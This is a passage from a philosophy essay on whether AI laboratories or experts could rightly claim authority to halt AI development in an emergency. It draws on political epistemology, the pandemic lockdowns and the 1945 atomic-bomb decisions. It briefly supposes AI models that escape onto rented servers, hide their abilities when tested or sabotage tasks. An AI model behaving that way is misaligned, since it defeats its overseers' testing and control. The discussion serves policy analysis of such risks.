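Viehoff has a single country in mind, but the danger from AI crosses borders. A laboratory that claimed authority to order a worldwide halt would need most people in most countries to have reason to obey it in particular. That includes developers in China, who have no reason to prefer an American company's judgment to their own. Viehoff adds that when coordination matters enough, experts who can't achieve it will often lack authority even over people who recognise them. A few researchers who trusted Anthropic and stopped work when it ordered them to would do little for anyone's safety if everyone else carried on.

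Viehoff's argument doesn't rely on Estlund's disputed distinction between qualified and unqualified objections, or on any belief in equality. He remarks that even slaveholders would have to meet the identifiability condition to justify a master's authority by his superior knowledge. But Viehoff's conclusion depends on facts, because his objection to a person's rule would disappear if most people could recognise that same person as the better judge.

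### Obeying someone because she is an expert

Viehoff calls a policy of obedience transparent if people know that expertise justifies it. Patients choose doctors roughly this way. They can't test a doctor's knowledge directly, so they look at where she trained and how often patients have sued her. Because they treat these facts as signs of skill, they will stop relying on a degree from a medical school if they learn that its teaching has got worse.

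The problem in politics is that governments give final orders. Parents, for example, must send their children to school whether or not they think schooling is worthwhile. Someone who ruled because of her expertise would therefore need to be good at weighing everything relevant to a decision, which requires moral judgment as well as technical knowledge.

People who can't make shoes can still judge a shoemaker by whether the shoes fit. They have no such test for a moral judge, whose past decisions they can only compare with what they themselves think after careful reflection. Viehoff leaves open that someone could find a better moral judge. She might notice that a friend often sees at once what she accepts only after days of thought, and so have reason to follow the friend when time is short. But people whose views still differ after days of thought will choose different friends to follow.

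Citizens can't settle who should rule by looking at how people reach their judgments. They can fairly easily see that someone is unbiased or thinks carefully, but many people have these qualities, so citizens couldn't use them to choose one ruler. An exceptional sensitivity to moral considerations might distinguish one person, but citizens would have to use their own moral views to recognise it, and they would disagree again.

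### Obeying whoever holds the mark

Under an opaque policy, people obey whoever has a certain identifying feature, without knowing that expertise justifies their obedience. A small child obeys her mother because she is her mother, and benefits from the mother's better judgment without thinking about it. If a whole country obeyed the head of a certain religious order, and the heads of that order happened to be wise, everyone would follow the same expert and be better off.

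Viehoff expects such an arrangement to go bad. Rulers receive respect, money and gifts, so people will try to acquire the mark without the wisdom. The citizens won't notice, because they never knew what the mark was supposed to indicate. The rulers could tell them to look for a better mark, but would lose power by doing so. Normally no higher authority can step in when a country's rulers fail, as the state can when parents do. Viehoff doubts that letting voters remove incompetent rulers would keep rulers reliable enough. If it did, he thinks the result would be a democratic epistocracy that might not trouble democrats much.

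The most likely mark of expertise in AI is having built the most capable model. This correlates somewhat with technical knowledge, but a company can also get ahead by buying more chips and hiring other companies' staff. If the public deferred to the market leader, it might be deferring to the company that had worried least about safety while building its lead. Viehoff's point about the missing supervisor is weaker here, because a government stands above the company and could correct the public's mistake. But if the government can overrule the company, the government has final authority.

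### Signs that the public can read

Whether the two conditions hold for AI risk depends on what ordinary people can find out about their advisers. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between specialists who disagree, and is cautiously hopeful. Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more confident that people with a high-school education and web access can tell which scientists to trust.

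Credentials are the easiest sign to check. Anderson ranks scientific advisers, with laypeople at the bottom and people with science degrees just above them. Near the top are researchers who publish regularly in the field, then those whose work other specialists build on, and finally the leaders who have won its main prizes. She thinks trust should rise steeply across these top levels. Iskra Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, also considers institutional credentials a layperson's best guide, though a self-taught expert may lack them, as Srinivasa Ramanujan did before other mathematicians recognised him.

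The ladder works reasonably well for identifying who understands AI models, but much less well for identifying who is right about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. All three are on the top rung, while Yudkowsky, who has no university degree but has written about the danger for more than twenty years, would be on the bottom one.

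Experts also give advice that goes beyond their credentials. Fileva points out that the epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020 were experts on the spread of the virus, but recommending lockdowns also meant weighing infections against loneliness and lost income. No university trains people to decide whether the world should stop building AI, and it's hard to imagine an exam in the subject that people with different values would all accept.

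Agreement among experts is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it. Goldman shows this with probability theory. Suppose a researcher would call an AI system dangerous 80 per cent of the time if it was, and 20 per cent of the time if it wasn't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it should move a novice from even odds to 80 per cent. A second, equally reliable and fully independent researcher who agrees multiplies the odds by four again, which brings the novice to about 94 per cent. But if the second researcher just repeats what the first says, he would have repeated a false warning as readily as a true one, so his agreement adds nothing. A colleague who agrees with her only some of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right.

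In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general, though he accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by the number of experts on each side. A copied opinion might carry some information, for instance, if the person who copied it had chosen carefully whom to copy.

An open letter about AI with a thousand signatures may represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgments, because many AI safety researchers read the same essays and rely on the same few funders. People who dismiss the danger also pick up opinions from their colleagues. Agreement would be better evidence if it came from people with different training and interests who had tried to find flaws in one another's reasoning.

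Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, and then to accept it. In 2010, she found the consensus on climate change through a simple web search and a few Wikipedia articles. These led to a survey in which 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity was a significant cause of warming, and to a literature review that found no paper rejecting the theory. AI researchers have reached no such consensus about catastrophe. Suspending judgment also favours the laboratories, which carry on building while the public waits.

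Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of their expertise. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something others don't. Part of the dispute about AI can be tested this way, because people who don't understand the mathematics can still check who correctly predicted when models would pass a particular examination, or who predicted that models would deceive their testers.

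People can't tell whom to believe about extinction from forecasters' records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and forecasters with proven records did about equally well on such questions, although the specialists had rated extinction much more likely. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction after it comes true, while the sceptics' forecasts look better with every safe year, even if the danger is real but further off.

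An expert's freedom from bias is useful evidence when only one side has a stake. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Most prominent advisers on AI have some stake, including safety organisations, which raise money from worried people. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero asks what people should do when all the experts may be biased, which he suspects is often the case. Knowing about an expert's stake gives people a reason to discount the advice, but it doesn't help them find another expert to obey.

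People can also watch experts argue. Goldman takes it as some evidence that one expert knows more if she answers every objection and her opponent answers none, though a fluent speaker can create the same impression. Anderson's test is whether someone keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. She imagines a critic of evolution who says there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist list the ancestors of the whale, and repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that he hasn't answered. This is probably the best way to rule people out on AI risk, whether they are alarmed or dismissive, but it still leaves serious people on both sides.

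A careful citizen could use these signs to find people who know how AI systems behave, so the identifiability condition can often be met on narrow technical questions. She can't use them to work out which person or company should decide whether AI development stops, and people may choose different experts even when the signs are good. Anderson describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communal values judged them trustworthy experts, but only 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent.

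That result alone doesn't defeat the convergence condition, which concerns whom people have reason to obey, not whom they trust. People who misjudged the climate scientists could have judged them better from the evidence they had. But two citizens could both use the evidence well and still choose different experts on whether to halt AI, because one cares most about avoiding catastrophe and the other about curing diseases sooner. Neither would have reason to obey the other's expert, so no laboratory would have authority over both.

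### Technical orders and the use of force

Viehoff's argument counts mainly against authority based on moral expertise. He accepts that technical experts can have authority over people who already have a duty, if the experts' knowledge helps them fulfil it. A doctor on a plane might have this authority when directing another passenger through a resuscitation. He suggests that if citizens had a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, they might have to follow the chief scientist's instructions on how to do it. Similarly, if a legislature banned the training of AI systems likely to escape human control, companies might have a duty to obey engineers who could tell which systems those were. But the engineers couldn't create that duty by deciding for themselves that the danger outweighed the benefits.

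Both of Viehoff's conditions concern the duty to obey, so neither settles whether a laboratory may use force without asking for obedience. He remarks that it is hard to see how a state could justify enforcing a law on people who haven't consented to it unless every alternative to compliance was unacceptable anyway. He considers the lack of an acceptable alternative necessary but not sufficient. If the same standard applies to laboratories, a laboratory that was right about an approaching disaster might meet it and still have no right to use force.

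## Emergencies in which there is little time to ask

The epistocratic claim is most plausible when there is no time to persuade anyone. Suppose a catastrophe is days away, one laboratory can see it coming, and everyone else would need weeks to be convinced. If the laboratory has to wait for agreement, everyone may die first. Most people already accept something like this on a small scale. When someone collapses in the street, bystanders do what a nurse tells them without voting on it first.

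A shortage of time explains why a laboratory might not ask first, but it doesn't explain why others should obey that particular laboratory or why it may use force on them. Philosophers have used two cases, both involving aeroplanes, to work out what else is needed to justify these things in an emergency.

### The doctor and the flight attendant

The doctor on the plane in Viehoff's example can't resuscitate the patient himself, so he tells another passenger how to do it. The helper ought to do as the doctor says, and to do it because the doctor says it. But the helper already had a duty to try to save the patient, since trying would be only a small burden, and the doctor just tells him how. If there were no duty to resuscitate, perhaps because the patient had refused it in advance, the doctor's instructions would not create one.

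A flight attendant's orders in an emergency may bind people even when the orders are mistaken. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), Estlund imagines a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a crash. She says to a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!", and Estlund thinks Joe would be wrong to refuse. She then sends him to fetch bandages, while Joe correctly believes that finding fresh water is more urgent. Estlund holds that he should fetch the bandages anyway, "unless the stakes were especially high". If Joe had to follow her only when she was right, she would have leadership but not authority.

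Joe never agreed to the attendant's authority, so Estlund has to explain how he came under it. Consent sometimes doesn't count, as when someone agrees at gunpoint, and Estlund sees no reason why a refusal should always count. He suggests that a refusal can be void if it was wrong to refuse, which leaves Joe in the same position as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. It suits emergencies well because Joe would have the same duty even if the attendant had no time to ask him, as long as he would have been wrong to refuse if asked.

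Wrongful refusals are not always void. Someone who has often borrowed a friend's car may be wrong to refuse to lend his own car in return, but the friend still may not take it. A flatmate who never lets anyone play the stereo, however, eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund isn't sure exactly where the line falls, but he suspects it has to do with whether ignoring the refusal would let someone interfere with another person's body or property. Treating a refusal of authority as void, he writes, "does not permit anyone to do anything", including issue the commands.

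Suppose a laboratory resembles the flight attendant in every respect, so that its rivals would be wrong to refuse its orders. They would have a duty to switch off their machines when it told them to, but if they ignored the order, the laboratory would not gain permission to switch the machines off itself. Normative consent therefore can't justify a pivotal act such as burning the world's AI processors, because that act interferes with other people's property.

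### What Joe owes

Estlund's main critics think that consent adds nothing to his explanation. Nicolas Frank (2016), in *Against Normative Consent*, presents this as a dilemma. If Joe already has a duty to obey the attendant, because that is how to resolve the emergency, saying that he should have consented explains nothing further. If he has only a looser duty to help, which he could fulfil in several ways, he doesn't have to choose obedience.

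Estlund partly anticipated this objection, replying that the reasons that make a refusal wrong need not already amount to authority. If a driver asks a passenger to follow his requests about looking after the car, it may be wrong to refuse simply because refusing would be very rude, even though the driver has no authority yet. This deals with the charge that consent is superfluous, but it doesn't explain why Joe must accept the attendant's orders when he could help in another way.

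James Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, doesn't share Estlund's intuition about Joe. In Hall's version of the case, Joe has survival training, and the attendant sends him for firewood although other people could gather it and he could be treating the wounded. Joe obeys, and someone dies. Hall concludes that Joe should follow her lead where it helps but shouldn't put himself under her authority. He adds that even if she had authority, only orders that serve the rescue could bind Joe. She couldn't oblige him to pay for her expertise with the money in his wallet, or to tie up a passenger who had disobeyed her.

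Hall's example is persuasive partly because the reader knows that Joe is right. Real survivors can't tell which of them has spotted a mistake and which only thinks so, and if they all act on their own corrections, the rescue may fail. That risk is a good reason to go along with small errors, regardless of what anyone would have consented to. Frank and Hall probably have the stronger argument about where Joe's duty comes from, but he still has a duty to help, and usually a good reason to do it her way.

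The importance of a task does not by itself create such a duty. Estlund points out that a temple to the true god might be enormously valuable, yet believers could not conscript other people to build it. By contrast, someone organising the rescue of a drowning swimmer can call on whoever is nearby. A laboratory therefore has to show that its emergency resembles the rescue, which takes more than saying that the stakes are high.

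### Two AI emergencies

After the crash, everyone can see the danger and wants the same thing. The task is narrow and will be over fairly soon. The passengers recognised the attendant's role before anything went wrong, and they give up little by obeying her. An AI emergency might have all these features or almost none of them.

Suppose a laboratory discovers that a copy of its model has escaped and is running on rented machines in four data centres. Its engineers ring the operators, tell them which machines are affected, and ask them to disconnect those machines from the network. Suppose instead that the laboratory concludes from its own tests that the next generation of models, including its rivals', will probably be uncontrollable. It orders every developer in the world to stop training until further notice.

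The data-centre operators can see from their own records that something is using their machines. The developers can't see the danger in the same way, because the evidence is a set of test results and a forecast, and experts disagree widely about such forecasts. After a plane crash, passengers can see the emergency for themselves and need the flight attendant's expertise only to know what to do next. The laboratory, however, would be asking its rivals to trust its expertise on whether there is an emergency at all.

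The operators also share the engineers' goal, since they don't want an escaped program on their machines, and they would lose only a weekend's revenue. The rival developers don't want to die either, but they also want to stay in business, and some believe their models will help cure diseases or keep their country safe. A halt could bankrupt them and could delay a treatment until it is too late for some patients.

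Estlund's exception for especially high stakes raises a further problem. Joe must obey the mistaken order to fetch the bandages because the mistake is modest. If a rival correctly believes that a halt would put a more reckless developer in the lead, the mistake is not modest, and on Estlund's account the rival may have no duty to obey. A laboratory that says the survival of humanity is at stake makes its order sound more urgent, but also weakens its claim to obedience if the order is wrong.

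Disconnecting four sets of machines is a narrow task that might be finished by Monday. A worldwide halt would last until the laboratory thought AI was safe, which could take decades. Enforcing it would require inspecting data centres and chip sales, so the laboratory would be doing the work of a government.

A state comes closer than a laboratory to having the attendant's role, because laws can give ministers emergency powers in advance and citizens know who the ministers are. A laboratory that gives orders to its competitors is more like a passenger who announces that he is in charge. But a state's recognised role ends at its borders, and its officials may depend on a laboratory to tell them that anything is wrong.

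A state could also declare an emergency to continue developing AI. It might say that a foreign rival was about to build a decisive system and that there was no time to test its own system. If the evidence came from secret intelligence, the public could not see that danger, and people worldwide would bear the risk from the untested system. Urgency does not support this claim any more than it supports an order to halt.

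### Lockdowns and the standard of evidence

The COVID-19 pandemic was a real emergency in which governments coerced people at short notice, partly on the advice of experts. On 5 April 2020, as many as 4.4 billion people were under full or partial lockdown. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) accept that a government could in theory justify a lockdown. But they argue that a state must meet a standard of evidence before taking away people's liberties, as it must before imprisoning a suspect. In their view, governments relied on poor data and models for decisions that did great harm, especially to the very poor. They conclude that this violated the competence principle, which Brennan had earlier applied to juries and voters. They don't specify exactly how good the evidence must be, but say that governments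 fell below any plausible standard.

An obvious objection is that staying open was also a high-stakes choice. In a summary of the paper on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, the three philosophers concede that if the only question were which policy would do more good, the evidence was too poor to justify either course. But they say that liberals treat freedom as the default and require a stronger justification for a greater restriction.

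In *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White (2021) reply that such high standards would effectively rule out action in urgent situations. They use the philosopher Tom Sorell's definition of an emergency as a situation, often unforeseen, with a risk of great harm and a need to act quickly to avert or reduce it. The harm may happen before the evidence can meet ordinary standards.

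Van Basshuysen and White also dispute the facts. Researchers at Imperial College London, whose model helped to change British policy, projected peak demand for 4,000 intensive-care beds in the scenario closest to what Britain then did. At the April peak, patients with the virus occupied roughly 3,900 in England alone. Van Basshuysen and White conclude only that this argument fails to show the lockdowns were unjustified, not that the lockdowns were justified.

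Waiting for better evidence certainly did harm. Jonathan Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, cites later modelling estimates that between 20,000 and 28,000 people in England had caught the virus by 2 March 2020, and between 1.9 and 2.3 million by 23 March, when the national lockdown began. On those figures, the total doubled about every three days, so a week's delay multiplied it more than fourfold. The public inquiry into the pandemic found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, according to *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025).

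Those deaths are a strong argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but a much weaker one for letting experts rule. As late as 10 March, the British government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, favoured milder measures. Its members feared that suppressing the virus too aggressively in spring would cause a disastrous second wave in autumn, and a paper they discussed that day recommended using only some of the available measures. They changed their advice between 16 and 18 March. If they had been in charge a week earlier, they would presumably have ordered the milder plan.

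Birch thinks the scientific advisers' main mistake in 2020 was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions, not endorsing a strategy. In normal times, he argues, advisers should explain what each policy would do without recommending one, so that the public can hold politicians responsible for the choice. In a grave emergency, they may say outright what the government should do. Some choices in 2020 were what he calls mixed judgements. For example, whether to begin with strict measures and relax them depended both on how the virus spread and on how much weight to give liberty. In his view, urgency entitles experts to advise more bluntly on such choices, but ministers still make them.

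A laboratory that warned of an AI catastrophe would find it harder to convince people than epidemiologists did with COVID-19. By mid-March 2020 the virus had filled hospitals in northern Italy, and people elsewhere could see what was coming. An AI catastrophe may not be preceded by a smaller one from which people could learn that the laboratory was right.

The default of freedom also gives a less definite answer for AI, because a developer can claim the freedom to train its model and its neighbours can claim freedom from the danger this creates. People who went out while infectious raised the same problem in 2020. The standard of evidence should therefore apply both to a laboratory that wants to stop its rivals by force and to one that wants to expose the public to its own system.

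### Which powers, and for how long

Some emergency powers survive these objections. A laboratory may shut down its own systems at once, tell ministers bluntly what they ought to do, and direct people who already have a duty to help. If the laboratory's model has escaped, data-centre operators should disconnect the machines its engineers name, even if one or two turn out to be harmless. But the engineers can't use the emergency to demand a rival's files, just as the flight attendant can't demand Joe's wallet.

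If one operator refused and the laboratory could disconnect the machines remotely, it might be justified in doing so, like someone who takes a drunk driver's keys. As with the keys, the justification would be the danger, not the engineers' knowledge, and it would not extend to the operator's other machines.

The doctor on the plane gives instructions until it lands and paramedics come aboard. A laboratory's power to direct others should likewise last only until it can reach someone with the authority to decide, which will often take hours, not months. Governments' emergency powers also need a time limit. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week, but most of its temporary powers were to expire after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep them.

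Yudkowsky's two-year deadline is a long time compared with that week. Believers in pivotal acts may be right to doubt that governments will listen, but a laboratory that has warned people and persuaded no one can't claim that it had no time to warn them.

Claimants can also create the shortage of time themselves. The UK Covid Inquiry (2025), in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments of the United Kingdom had done and failed to do. A laboratory that hid alarming results for six months would also be partly to blame if the danger then left no time for consultation. It might still be right to act at the last moment, but it would be accountable for having hidden the results. A company that had spent years preparing to disable its rivals would have had time to ask.

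At first, the people who noticed an apparent emergency may be the only ones who can judge whether it is real. If they also have the final say, a false alarm gives them the same powers as a real one. Someone independent therefore has to be able to examine the evidence soon afterwards, end the emergency, and penalise anyone who invented or prolonged it. For a laboratory, that could be a regulator or a court, and for a government, a court or the legislature. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* notes that the inquiry's recommendations included greater parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers.

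Such a review is most useful when someone can still undo the action. After a false alarm, the operators could reconnect their machines. If a laboratory had destroyed its rivals' hardware, a court could punish it and award damages, but could not restore the lost months or undo what the rivals' governments had done in response.

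## What technical knowledge of AI risk settles and what it leaves open

A judge who reviewed a laboratory's emergency halt would have to separate what its engineers had found out from what they had assumed. "The danger justified a halt" sounds like one finding, but anyone who asserts it has answered at least five questions:

1. How do the models behave?
2. How fast will their abilities grow?
3. How will governments and rival developers respond?
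4. How good or bad would each outcome be?
5. Which risks may some people impose on others?

Anyone who decides to carry on developing AI has answered them too.

### Who is expert on what

A laboratory's staff know best how its models behave, but their knowledge comes mostly from their tests. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in public use. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, people have kept finding new abilities in leading models for months after their release. A model that can tell when it is being tested may also hide what it can do.

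AI researchers and professional forecasters can estimate how fast AI abilities will grow by extending a trend, such as the rapid increase in the length of the tasks that models complete. But they can't determine from the trend alone at what point a model becomes dangerous.

The harm done by a halt to AI development can depend on how institutions respond, and engineers have no special knowledge of that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the argument that AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If trials are the main source of delay, a two-year halt might delay cures by much less than two years. If regulators found a faster way to test drugs, the same halt would harm patients more.

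No profession is expert on how bad each outcome would be, although specialists can supply parts of the answer. An economist can estimate the income that a halt would destroy, for example. Häggström's figures show how much remains after that. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts, on average, to 8,000 deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and if their lives count as well, the same chance amounts to 10 billion deaths. The second figure is more than a million times the first, and no test of a model could show which one to use. (Häggström himself distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.)

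Moral philosophers have thought harder about such choices than most people, and they can point out contradictions in people's views. But they disagree with one another. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that deep disagreement between reasonable people should leave everyone uncertain about the right values. If so, nobody can justify imposing an answer just by showing that it is correct.

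Who may impose a risk is a separate question, because a policy can do more good than harm overall and still wrong someone. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. AI companies have asked hardly anyone about the risks they impose. Häggström doubts that they could get consent from each person, since giving everyone a veto would stop any project that affected many people. He concludes that they need the collective consent of a well-informed public, given democratically. Their technical knowledge gives them no greater say in that decision than anyone else has.

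### How sure is sure enough

Values also affect how scientists answer the factual questions. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

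Simple arithmetic makes "strong enough" more exact. Suppose that halting AI development would cause a loss *C* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that otherwise has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. The average loss from continuing is then *pL*, so halting is the better choice when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

Two ministers accept everything a laboratory has told them, including its estimate that *p* is 5 per cent. One thinks the catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as the halt, so her threshold for halting is 10 per cent and she votes to carry on. The other thinks it would be 50 times as bad, so his threshold is 2 per cent and he votes to halt. Better tests could lead them to vote the same way only by moving the estimate above 10 per cent or below 2 per cent.

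Few halts would remove the whole danger. If a halt removes only a fraction *r* of it, the threshold rises to *C*/(*rL*). Suppose the second minister learns that many developers would ignore the halt, so it would remove only a third of the danger. His threshold rises to 6 per cent and he now votes to carry on, though his values and his estimate of the danger have not changed. If the halt would make catastrophe more likely by putting a more reckless developer in the lead, no value of *p* could justify it.

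A few people have stated their thresholds openly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept for the sake of AI. According to Häggström, Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below half at the 35th.

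PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. That figure would be useful, but a company that published it would still have to explain why it was low enough. Rudner had raised the same problem about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, when he asked how sure its scientists had needed to be that the first explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered that question. Häggström recounts that three of the project's physicists studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found it very unlikely. In their report, dated 1946, a year after the first test, they still called further work "highly desirable".

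### Why scientists can't just report the odds

Scientists could report probabilities and leave the thresholds to politicians. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, which takes the same kind of judgment. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because she can offer a rough estimate without treating it as settled.

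Heather Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Researchers risk error long before they report anything, when they choose a method, classify unclear data or interpret a result, and politicians never see most of these choices.

Douglas gives the example of a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which researchers gave different doses to groups of 50 female rats. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in liver tumours. Some scientists concluded that dioxin was safe below a certain dose. Others pointed out that a group of 50 can't reveal one extra cancer in every hundred animals, which would mean many cancers in a population of millions. Douglas considers both readings plausible. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. The higher limits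 risked failing to protect people's health, while the lower ones risked being stricter than necessary. Douglas argues that scientists should weigh those consequences when they choose between the readings, but should not treat wanting something to be true as evidence for it.

Testing an AI model involves similar choices. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000. Engineers who test it on 500 tasks have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no sabotage. If they test it on 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Stopping at 500 saves time and money but makes it more likely that a model that sabotages tasks will pass. A minister who reads only "we found no sabotage" accepts that trade-off without knowing that the engineers made it.

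Even if experts can't avoid value judgments, they don't have to make the final decision. For example, engineers who have to choose how many tasks to run can tell other people the number they chose, and those people can demand more.

### The physicists of June 1945

In June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the American Secretary of War, asked four of the physicists who built the atomic bomb how the United States should first use it. Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi formed the committee's scientific panel. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the next paragraph, they wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

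The physicists rejected a harmless demonstration because they could propose none that was likely to end the war. They had the expertise to work out what a demonstration would look like, but whether it would persuade the Japanese government to surrender was a question about Japanese politics, and whether an alternative was "acceptable" was a moral question. They mentioned an obligation to help save American lives but did not mention Japanese lives.

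Other scientists on the project understood the physics too and came to the opposite conclusion. In the *Franck Report* (1945), they also said they did not presume to speak with authority on national and international policy, but they wanted to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The panel told the committee about this disagreement. The committee sided with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information.

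The committee didn't take all of the panel's advice. The four physicists had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. On Russia, the committee decided only that President Truman should mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon. Officials made the decisions, as they should have, but they relied on four physicists to predict how the Japanese government would react.

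### Dahl's case against nuclear guardians

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that nuclear weapons gave the best case for rule by experts, because few decisions are so complex and none could harm more people. He argued against expert rule in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, and summarised his argument in a lecture, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He called such rulers guardians, after Plato, and said they would need technical knowledge, moral understanding, and enough virtue to pursue the common good instead of their own.

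Nuclear strategists had the technical knowledge, but someone also had to decide whether to threaten a war it would be monstrous to fight, whether to retaliate after losing one's cities, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think strategists were better than other people at making these decisions, and he suspected their work might even dull their moral sense.

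Dahl asked his audience to imagine two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, almost every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. He said there could be no expert answer to such a choice. Even people who agreed about all the probabilities and about how bad each outcome was could choose differently, because some want above all to avoid the worst case. The *C*/*L* rule leaves this out, since it assumes that everyone is willing to choose by average outcomes.

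Dahl also thought that technical experts often misjudge how the world will react to them. For example, the United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each of its missiles. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries return to single warheads. Many critics had predicted this from common sense. The planners misjudged their rival despite understanding missiles, and an AI laboratory that planned to halt or outrun its competitors could easily make the same mistake.

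This example shows that experts made a mistake, but not that voters would have avoided it. Another of Dahl's examples counts against elected leaders, because it describes presidents who had the authority to start a nuclear war but had barely learned how to use it. The official in charge of the briefcase with the president's nuclear launch codes wrote that, in his time, no new president received more than one briefing on its contents, and that no president could open it.

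Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that governing requires. That is probably true, but Dahl would answer that nobody has found a satisfactory way to pick those people, or to remove them when they fail. He did not object to delegating power to experts as long as the public could take it back. Guardians would hold power permanently, and the public could remove them only by revolution.

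Nuclear weapons, however, are a poor model of public control. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war, according to Sterre van Buuren in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern these weapons democratically, because most of the people they could kill live elsewhere and have no say. A government that decides for the whole world whether AI development continues is undemocratic for the same reason.

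### Whether anyone knows the probability

The two ministers accepted 5 per cent as the laboratory's estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can supply such a figure for human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. The first is to use past events, as insurers do to estimate the risk of a car accident, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings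 dressed up as numbers".

A good track record wouldn't do much to show that a forecaster is accurate about very unlikely events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Such unlikely events make up so few of their forecasts that, on one common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would score higher.

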